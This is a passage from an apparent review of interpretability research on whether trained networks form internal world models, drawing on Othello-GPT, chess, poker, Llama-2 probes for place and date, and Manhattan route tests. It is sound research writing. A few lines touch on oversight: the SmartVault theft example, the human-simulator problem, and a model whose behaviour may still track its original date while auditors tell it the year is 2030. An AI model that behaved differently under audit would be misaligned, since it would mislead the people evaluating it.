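A separate argument applies to predictors, which is how language models start out. For example, a source might print a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeat this cycle forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point sees a 1 and then a 0. Either the 0 was the random digit and a 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and a 1 comes next. These are equally likely, so the odds for the next digit are even, just as they were before the observer saw anything. But the observer now knows more, because the next digit will reveal exactly where the source is in its cycle. A predictor that stored only the odds for the next digit would lose this information and make worse predictions later.

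The best possible predictor therefore has to keep track of a probability for each hidden state of the source. Write $\eta$ for the row of these probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ for the table of chances that the source prints $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. After seeing $x$, the predictor should update to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

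*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for these probabilities in small transformers. One source had three hidden states, so each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear regression on the transformer's 64 final-layer activations reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually in the regression's output during training, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled which point belonged to which input.

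A second source tested whether the transformer kept information it didn't need to predict the next symbol. Here many different sets of probabilities imply the same odds for what comes next. The regression failed on each layer alone but worked on all the layers together, so probing one layer at a time would have missed the representation. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true ones ($R^2 = 0.95$), while differences in the next-symbol odds explained them much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

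This is good evidence that training for prediction can produce an internal estimate of a hidden state, and that a linear probe can read it. But Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the probabilities linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear form that training happened to produce. They also didn't test whether the trained transformers use the representation. Their sources had only three to five hidden states, whereas a model of natural language would have to compress its estimate, and nobody knows what it would discard.

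### When training favours the true variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, address the form of the representation. They assume that a set of hidden yes-or-no variables generates the data, and that training finds the simplest solution that fits. A task is more complex if it combines more variables at once. For example, determining whether one lamp is on has complexity 1, and determining whether an even number of three lamps are on has complexity 3.

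A network trained on only one task gains nothing by finding the hidden variables, because computing the answer directly from the data is never more complex. With many tasks, the network can compute the variables once and reuse them. But if the tasks are sampled uniformly from all possible tasks, any representation that keeps the necessary information is equally good on average, so the true variables have no advantage. They do have an advantage if simple tasks are somewhat more common. In that case, in the limit of infinitely many tasks, the simplest solution recovers every hidden variable, though their order may change and "yes" and "no" may be swapped.

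Probes and retargeting need this kind of guarantee, but real training only roughly favours simple solutions. The network's architecture also matters, and Zhang and colleagues prove that an unsuitable one can make a scrambled version of the variables the simplest solution. Their theorem also assumes that the common tasks are simple in terms of the variables people hope to find. A preference for simplicity would favour a predictor for the SmartVault's camera that represents the diamond's location if this made most of its predictions simpler. If representing surfaces and patches of light made them simpler still, it would favour that instead.

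## Do models trained on games represent and use the board?

The theorems don't establish what form a world model takes in actual trained networks. Board games are convenient for studying this because researchers know the true state of the game after every move. They can check a probe's output against the real board, or edit the network's activations to change one piece and work out exactly which moves should become legal.

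In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves. The models mostly predicted legal moves, as if they were tracking the pieces, but the researchers did not examine how they might be doing it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, examined the internals of a network trained on the simpler game of Othello. This network, Othello-GPT, has become the standard test case.

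### Learning from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know whose it is now.

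Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It receives a list of the squares played so far and predicts the next one. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nothing tells it that the words stand for squares, that discs have colours, or which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games.

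On games it had not seen, the synthetic version's first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another version without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the time. This rules out memorising whole games, but the network could still have been using narrow rules, since the same local patterns of discs arise after every opening.

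### Reading and flipping discs

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Their best error rate on the championship version was 9.4 percent.

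To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. A single edit tended not to last, because the next layer could restore the original colour from information the edit hadn't changed, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network onwards.

The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited network made an average of 2.68 errors, and the edited network made 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because the network can't have learned how to respond to these boards by seeing them in training.

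The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT, which predicts both players' moves, represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A direction in the activations that means "black" on one turn therefore means "white" on the next, so a linear probe can't use one direction to identify black discs on every turn. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

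This also made the network's representation of the board much simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could remove a disc in the same way, with an average of 0.02 errors. Another direction marked the discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it also changed the network's predictions. The network therefore represents both the board's current state and something about how it has just changed.

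Someone who tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no usable representation of the board. Its concepts were simple, but they weren't the ones the researchers first thought of. This is a mild case of the ontology mismatch that worries people who want to read a model's knowledge. It was fairly easy to fix because the researchers knew the game completely.

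In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how accurately someone could guess the board by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. This guess is right for 80 percent of squares, while the linear black-and-white probe was right for only 75 percent. The "mine or yours" probe scored 99 percent, compared with 81 percent for the same kind of guess, which is good evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

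### One board, many small rules

A transformer can't easily follow an Othello game the way a person would, by updating the board after each move. Once it has worked out the board after one move, that result is too deep in the network to be the starting point for working out the next. It has to work out each board from scratch, using a list of up to 60 moves and only eight layers.

A team that tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the state of the board with a large collection of heuristics. For example, when someone plays on A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied, the network shifts its estimates of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't take into account who owned the discs, and later layers have to correct the errors. The probes' readings of a square often went back and forth between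 layers, as one would expect if the network were adding together many unreliable rules.

The network seemed to choose moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and the team found neurons in three of the layers that detected about 75 percent of them almost perfectly. Some other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps identify legal moves because corner and edge moves are rarely legal early in the game. The team could not rule out that the network also contained a compact algorithm, but found no sign that it needed one.

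A network built from heuristics can still have a world model. Suppose a room is full of people who each watch a few squares and call out what they think has happened. A clerk weighs their calls and marks the result on a board, and a player in the next room chooses moves by looking only at that board. The watchers use crude rules and nobody in the room could explain the game, but the board is accurate, and changing a disc on it changes the player's move. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires only that the activations contain the board in a simple form, however the network worked it out.

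The heuristics still matter, because several of them may fail at once in an unusual position. The network's representation of the board would then be wrong, and a probe would recover the wrong board. A short program that applied the rules of Othello would not make this error.

The comparison also depends on the player having no other source of information, and the evidence for that is mixed. The 2024 team saw no sharp boundary between the layers that work out the board and those that choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the network may be able to use shortcuts. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still reduced the average number of errors from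 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using that representation.

More recent work suggests a clearer division between layers that work out the board and layers that use it. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a new network on Othello and edited it 20 moves into each game. A single edit worked after the fourth or fifth layer and failed from the sixth onwards. The later layers appeared to work out the legal moves from the board without using the list of moves again. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise describes a network that first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. If this is right, the heuristics that work out the board all feed into one shared representation, which methods for reading or editing the network need.

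### Small changes to the rules

A network can represent the board without using it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes experiments in which shallow Othello networks did not use their board representation, while deeper ones used it in their middle layers.

Brodjian and colleagues found that even small changes to the rules can have this effect. In some of their games, a player could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, without having to trap anything. In others, trapped discs kept their colour. They trained a network of the same size on each version and tried to flip discs in two ways. One used probes, as in the earlier studies. The other used an "inverse map", a small network trained to turn a board into activations, which then replaced the original activations at one layer.

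They scored each edit on a scale from −1 (the predictions still matched the original board) to +1 (the predictions matched the edited board). The decodability column below gives the fraction by which a linear probe reduces errors compared with always guessing the most common value for each square.

| Rules | Decodability | Best edit using a probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 97.5% | +0.83 | +0.81 |
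| Easier placement, with flips | 94.7% | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Easier placement, no flips | 98.8% | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 100% | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The board was easy to decode in every version, but editing through probes worked well only in standard Othello. The result in the last row arises because, without flips, every game under the standard placement rule fills in the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. The network never has to represent colour separately, and a probe can recover the board perfectly even from an untrained network.

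The third row is more surprising, because legal moves in that game still depend on the colours. However, the inverse map worked there, with a score of +0.86, when the researchers trained it on positions from a single point in the game. The network may therefore use the colours but represent them differently as the game goes on. If so, an edit that works after 20 moves might fail after 30.

Brodjian and colleagues suggest that whether a network represents the board depends on how much it has to remember to predict well. The more complicated the rules, the fewer ways there are to summarise past moves that are simpler than the board itself. This fits the earlier result that an optimal predictor must track the hidden state, but only as far as that state affects future observations. The explanation is still a hypothesis, tested on only four versions of one game.

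### Knowing the board and knowing the rules

A network that represents the board has a world model in the weaker sense. To have one in the stronger sense, it must also represent how moves change the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT could separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped nothing or was out of turn. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to about 7 percent near the end of a game. The error rate of 0.01 percent does not reflect this because it counts only the network's first choice.

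Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and T5. Prior training on ordinary language didn't reliably help, and often made the models worse. With the full set of synthetic games, all of them had error rates below 0.1 percent on single moves. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Independent errors can't explain that increase, since two chances of a 0.1 percent error would give only about 0.2 percent. On championship games, the two-move error rates were between 22 and 37 percent.

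Yuan and Søgaard also compared activations across models. They learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, in some cases without specifying which activations corresponded, and report accuracies of up to 99 percent. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. It suggests that different networks organise the game in similar ways, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But two networks could share a representation that neither uses, so the interventions on Othello-GPT seem to be better evidence.

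The hardest test of whether models have learned a game's rules comes from chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on different collections of chess games, using several training methods. The networks trained on the most data chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games. Each network then played Black against an adversary that always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

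The adversary forced networks trained on random games into an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games. If errors were scattered at random, a network that is right 99.75 percent of the time would make an illegal move in only about 16 percent of games with 70 replies. The adversary was therefore finding positions that the networks had not learned to handle.

The adversary beat a network trained on 16 million human games less often, in just under 40 percent of games. But this seems to be partly because the network steers towards familiar positions. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each side, the adversary succeeded 86 percent of the time. Many networks also became much less reliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although game length should make no difference to a player who looks only at the board.

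### Do chess networks use the board?

Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that editing a chess-playing language model's internal representation of the board made it choose moves that were legal on the edited board. He also found that such models represent the players' skill. Balogh and Jelasity were more pessimistic about most of their networks. When their adversary chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible, it was often worse than a random opponent at getting the network to play an illegal move. When the networks trained on the most data did play an illegal move, it was usually also illegal on the board read by the probe. Training a network to report the board in addition to predicting moves made almost no difference to how well it followed the rules.

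These findings conflict less than they appear to. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. In Othello, edits to the last layers also fail, because the network has already used the board by then. A probe there may be detecting what remains of a representation the network used earlier. Their results are good evidence that probing the last layer is a poor way to learn why a network made an illegal move, but the network could still be using the board in its middle layers. These models were also trained only to continue games, whereas Leela Chess Zero's network, which seems to look ahead, was trained to win them.

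### Poker and hidden cards

Chess and Othello players can see the whole board, but a poker player has to estimate the other players' cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A nonlinear probe could identify the type of hand a player held, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 80 percent for a linear probe.

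The type of hand follows from the player's own cards and those on the table, so identifying it doesn't require guessing hidden cards. A closer test probed the activations for the player's chance of winning when the model could see only that player's cards. The probe's estimates correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulation, accounting for about a third of the variation.

Kamel and colleagues describe this as evidence that the model has beliefs about the game. The model may have such beliefs, but the probes did not recover probabilities for the opponents' cards, which a full estimate of the hidden state would contain. The model's signal for the chance of winning was also strongest in the earliest layers, and the probe was nonlinear, so the probe may have computed part of the estimate itself. Without interventions, it is unclear whether the model uses the information when it predicts how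 a hand will continue.

### From games to language

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict can form a world model that people can read and edit. But the game makes this unusually likely. The state consists of 64 squares with three possible values each, and researchers can calculate all of them. When moves are random, the board and whose turn it is are enough to make the best possible prediction. In championship games, moves also depend on the players' strategies. Probes did worse on the network trained on those games, but it also had far less training data.

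Researchers can check every square of an Othello board, but they have no complete list of what a language model might represent, so they have to guess which concepts it uses. Even for Othello, whether they labeled pieces "black" or "mine" made a large difference to the results. Most facts about the world also have little effect on the next word of a text, so training does less to make a model track them. And Othello-GPT's whole network is available for one game, while a language model's capacity is divided among everything people write about.

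In another experiment, where prediction depended less directly on a neatly defined state, Brodjian and colleagues trained networks to predict what a simple camera would record as two discs moved around a flat room. Linear probes could recover the discs' positions fairly well, but using those probes to edit the networks' activations failed to move a disc in the predicted image. The networks seemed to be shifting and refining recent images instead of working out where the discs were. The researchers then changed the camera's viewpoint at every step and made the network compute its activations before it received the next viewpoint. In one version, the score for the simplest kind of edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

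Language models may get some of the same benefit from the variety of their training data, since different texts rely on the same facts in different ways. A model should therefore be more likely to form a usable representation of a fact that affects many predictions, such as which country a city is in, than of one that matters in a single unusual situation. Unfortunately, a strategy for detecting a clever theft from a vault depends on facts of the second kind.

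## Do probes for place and date reveal a map of the world?

Researchers can check what a language model represents about places and dates against thousands of known answers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this to look for a literal map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

### Coordinates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets. One contained 39,585 places around the world, such as cities, lakes and buildings, and two smaller ones contained places in the United States and New York City. The other three contained historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. The researchers ran each name or headline through the model, recorded the activations at its last word or word fragment, and trained a linear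 probe to predict the coordinates or date from those activations.

Each probe's score is its $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

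A probe could score well even if the model had no map. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in. The probe could learn from its training labels where France is and put both Lyon and Marseille in the middle of it, so the coordinates would come from the probe's training rather than from the model.

To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for places there from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents positions and that the probe learns only how to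 convert them into latitude and longitude. They accept that the model might instead use a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than guessing.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that tracked place or date, although nobody had trained those neurons to do so. In the 7-billion-parameter model, holding one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off one "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna. These results show that the model uses some information about place and date, but they are far from showing that it uses a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that these representations belong to a fuller causal world model, but say they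 haven't shown it.

### What word associations already contain

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test on the same places and historical figures, using word vectors instead of a language model. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, in this case 300, that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 on year of death. Probes trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death.

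The word vectors contain many small clues. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of western places are closer to American universities such as "ucla". None of these words gives a coordinate, but a probe can combine the clues to estimate one.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares all three on the names that have an article vector. The "within" columns give the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting each country's or century's average, so they measure only how well a probe orders items inside a group.

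| Probe trained on | Latitude ($R^2$) | Median error in location | Latitude within countries | Year of death ($R^2$) | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because each is already matched to the right place or person, and they come from the same encyclopedia as much of the data. But they show that fixed word associations can produce a high score.

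A high score is also weak evidence that a probe captures detail. Someone who knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed that country's average location, would score 0.96. Someone who knew only the century in which each person died would score almost exactly 1. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the right country even improves them. None of the probes could put people who died in the same century in order of death.

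Barenholtz then held out whole continents from the probes' training data, and every probe did worse on them than guessing the average location of the held-out places. With the Americas left out, the Llama-2 probe's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, which is most of the way to the other side of the world.

### Why text produces circles and curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace why word associations form something like a map to a symmetry in how people write. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each is, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are then as strongly associated as June and August, and moving every month forward by one leaves the associations unchanged.

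Karkada and colleagues prove that under this symmetry, a standard kind of word-vector model represents the months as a set of waves. Up to a rotation, the vector for month $m$ is

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; \ldots\right)$$

The first two numbers place the months on a circle. The later numbers cycle two or more times a year. Their amplitudes are smaller because the association between months weakens smoothly as the months get further apart, so these numbers only add ripples to the circle.

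Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places vary in two dimensions and form something like a curved sheet. A linear probe can still recover a date or a coordinate by adding waves together, since enough waves of different lengths can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. They also found similar slow waves across a map of the US states.

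If the model lays places out on a curved sheet, Barenholtz's test with missing continents is weaker evidence against a map of the world than it seems. A linear probe fitted to only part of a curve can't account for how the rest bends, so it could fail badly even if the model's layout of the world were quite good.

The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of months appearing near other months. Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and the months' associations with those words are enough to put the months in order.

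The circle reflects real structure in text, because seasons and distances affect what people write about. But a model that only compressed word counts would also have the circle, so finding one is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated. The proofs cover only word vectors, and language models also adapt to context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months' representations become more circular from layer to layer.

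### Did the model learn the map?

Li and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's result as an example where more work would be needed to show that the model learned a world model, and that a probe couldn't read the same information just as easily from the input.

Llama-2 begins by looking up a fixed vector for each piece of a name. In Barenholtz's comparison, averaging those vectors gives an $R^2$ of 0.53 for latitude, about the same as ordinary word vectors, and the later layers raise it to 0.88. So a rough map is present before the network processes the name, and the network's computation accounts for the improvement.

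Whether the rough map counts as learned depends on what one means by the input. The name "Marseille" contains no coordinates, so in the everyday sense the network learned all of the name's associations from its training text. Li and colleagues' stricter sense is useful because it separates what the network computes from what simple word counts would provide. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the names of 5,075 real cities with random ID numbers, so a network has to work out the geography from the geometry problems it trains on.

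### What Llama-2 adds

The best reply to Barenholtz is in the paper's own supporting analyses. Most of the variation in location is between countries, so training rewards a probe mainly for getting the country right. Its poor ordering of places within countries may therefore understate what the activations contain. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. On the full set of test places, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the simple word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

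Llama-2 therefore seems to represent something about where places lie within countries that simple word vectors don't capture. Barenholtz points out that richer word associations might still explain this. The same procedure found almost nothing for dates, with a correlation of 0.13 within centuries. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models, and tested no language model with more than 7 billion parameters.

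### Do models use what the probes find?

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the activations for city names in GPT-Neo, a small language model, and asked it which country each city was in. Edits that moved a probe's estimate of the city's location away from the true one reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero. Edits that moved the estimate towards the true location raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because pushing activations far enough from their normal range can disrupt a model's performance on almost any task.

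Moving a city to a chosen place in the model's representation is a better test, because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

Dates have been easier to edit.

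Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions in Llama-2's activations that predicted the birth years it gave for famous people. Moving the activations for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, along such a direction made the model answer 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Across 100 people, the size of the edit correlated with the year the model gave at 0.84. The correlation was only 0.55 for longitude.

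The edits also changed answers to other questions. Some of these changes are reasonable, since a person born later should also die later. But the edits had an average correlation of 0.58 with properties they weren't meant to change, compared with 0.85 for the intended ones. An edit to the population of Zittau, a German town, changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of these directions encode larger and smaller numbers in general. If so, the model uses the date direction, but that direction doesn't encode only dates.

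Models may use spatial information more readily when a text describes a scene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing the represented positions of objects changed the stated relation between them as intended in 446 of 600 cases. The edits always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but for "behind" they worked in only 5 of 100 cases. There is also some evidence that an accurate map would help a model generalise. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), giving a transformer cities' true coordinates raised its score for generalising on a new task from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17.

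Even a successful edit doesn't show whether a representation is about the world or about what people write. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but it would correctly predict how people finish the sentence, which is all that training on text prediction rewards. This is similar to the human simulator problem. For most cities, the facts match what people write, so probes for place can't tell us which of the two a model tracks.

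### Two versions of the current year

A model with one coherent timeline should place the present at a single point on it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the current year and by inferring it from their grammar. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past, so the researchers took the current year to be the first one at which the past tense became less likely than the present or future.

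In 13 models trained only to predict text, the grammatical year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The stated year became consistent only after later training on instructions and answers. The two years then agreed closely, so someone who looked only at the outputs would probably conclude that the models had a single sense of the date.

However, interventions on OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed that a single direction in the activations for a year controlled the tense of the verb. Replacing its value with the value from another year switched the tense as predicted. In the early layers, this also worked with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so the direction may partly track digits. Van Adrichem and colleagues found no such consistent mechanism for the year the model stated, and the parts of the network that mattered changed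 with the wording of the question.

The researchers then tried to change the year that a smaller version of the model treated as the present. When its instructions gave the year, the model stated it correctly for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched for only 1.7 percent. After retraining on data with every year moved forward by 200, the model stated that the year was 2223 but still used verb tenses as if it were 2022. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by verb tense, but not both at once. Qwen3.5-27B, the most successful of the other models tested, always stated the year it had been told, and its verb tenses matched that year about half the time.

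A model's choice of tense may be partly a habit of wording, which is weaker than a belief about the date. But if the tense and the stated date both came from one shared variable, changing that variable should have changed both. Suppose auditors tell a model that the year is 2030 to see how it would behave then. The model could give the right date when asked, while other parts of its behaviour still depended on the old one.

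## Is the internal model coherent, and do new tasks use it?

A model that states one date and implies another through its grammar is incoherent, but testing only one of the two would not reveal this. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed direct tests for incoherence. The tests require only a model's outputs and apply to any world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map.

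### Legal moves without a board

Researchers often judge a model of such a world by how often its next move is legal. This test would be enough if the model never made a mistake in any state, because it would then allow exactly the sequences that the real world allows. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a model can make almost no mistakes and still contain no information about the board.

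Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Consider a "model" that always picks a column at random. If a column holds 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible heights, and only one of them is full. The fraction of boards on which all seven columns are open is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

So the random model makes legal moves on more than 99 percent of boards without representing anything about them.

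A single move is often too short a test to tell two boards apart. Suppose the first column has room for three more discs on one board and five on another, and every other column is nearly empty. Any single move is legal on both boards, but dropping four discs in succession into the first column is legal only on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other.

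Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea, one for each half of coherence. Compression concerns two sequences that lead to the same state, after which a model should accept the same continuations. Write $q(s)$ for the state that sequence $s$ leads to and $L_m(s)$ for the continuations that the model accepts after $s$, meaning that it gives each step a probability above 1 percent. Then

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L_m(s_1) = L_m(s_2).$$

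The distinction test compares two sequences that lead to different states. The researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from the other. Recall is the fraction of these differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the fraction of differences in the model's output that are real. The random Connect-4 model would pass every compression test because it treats all sequences alike, but its recall is zero.

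### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southeast". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. On trips they had not seen, the transformers produced valid routes between 96 and 99 percent of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time.

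| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location recovered by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
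| Valid routes with a 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

All three networks look much worse on compression than on the measures in the first two rows, which alone would have suggested that they had a good map. Even the random-route network failed the compression test for half the states, although it scored a perfect 1.00 when the researchers looked only one turn ahead.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of that network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one, but the map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To test whether occasional errors on a correct map could explain this, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

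For the detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. (Quanta Magazine's account of blocked streets simplifies this.) The shortest-route network's training sequences averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would contain at least one. At that rate, 31 percent of the network's routes failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a route fail.

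Some of these failures follow from what the networks were trained to do. A network trained only on shortest routes gets little training signal to accept legal turns that lengthen the trip, which lowers its recall, and a detour puts it in a situation absent from its training data. This training explains its low compression less well, because the shortest way onward depends only on the taxi's location and destination.

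The random-route network failed half the compression tests, but it usually reached its destination even when the researchers overrode half its turns. A single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations was enough for a pair of routes to fail, so the network's incoherence may have little effect on ordinary navigation. It would matter more to someone editing the network, because an edit might work after one route to a corner but not after another.

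These results don't contradict the theorems on general agents. Those theorems cover agents that can reach many goals from any state, and the networks trained on shortest routes couldn't recover from one wrong turn.

### Othello openings and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for recall. The championship version scored 0.00 and 0.27, so it almost never treated two openings alike when they led to the same board. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of its moves with other legal ones, 5 percent of its games stayed legal, compared with 97 percent for the synthetic version.

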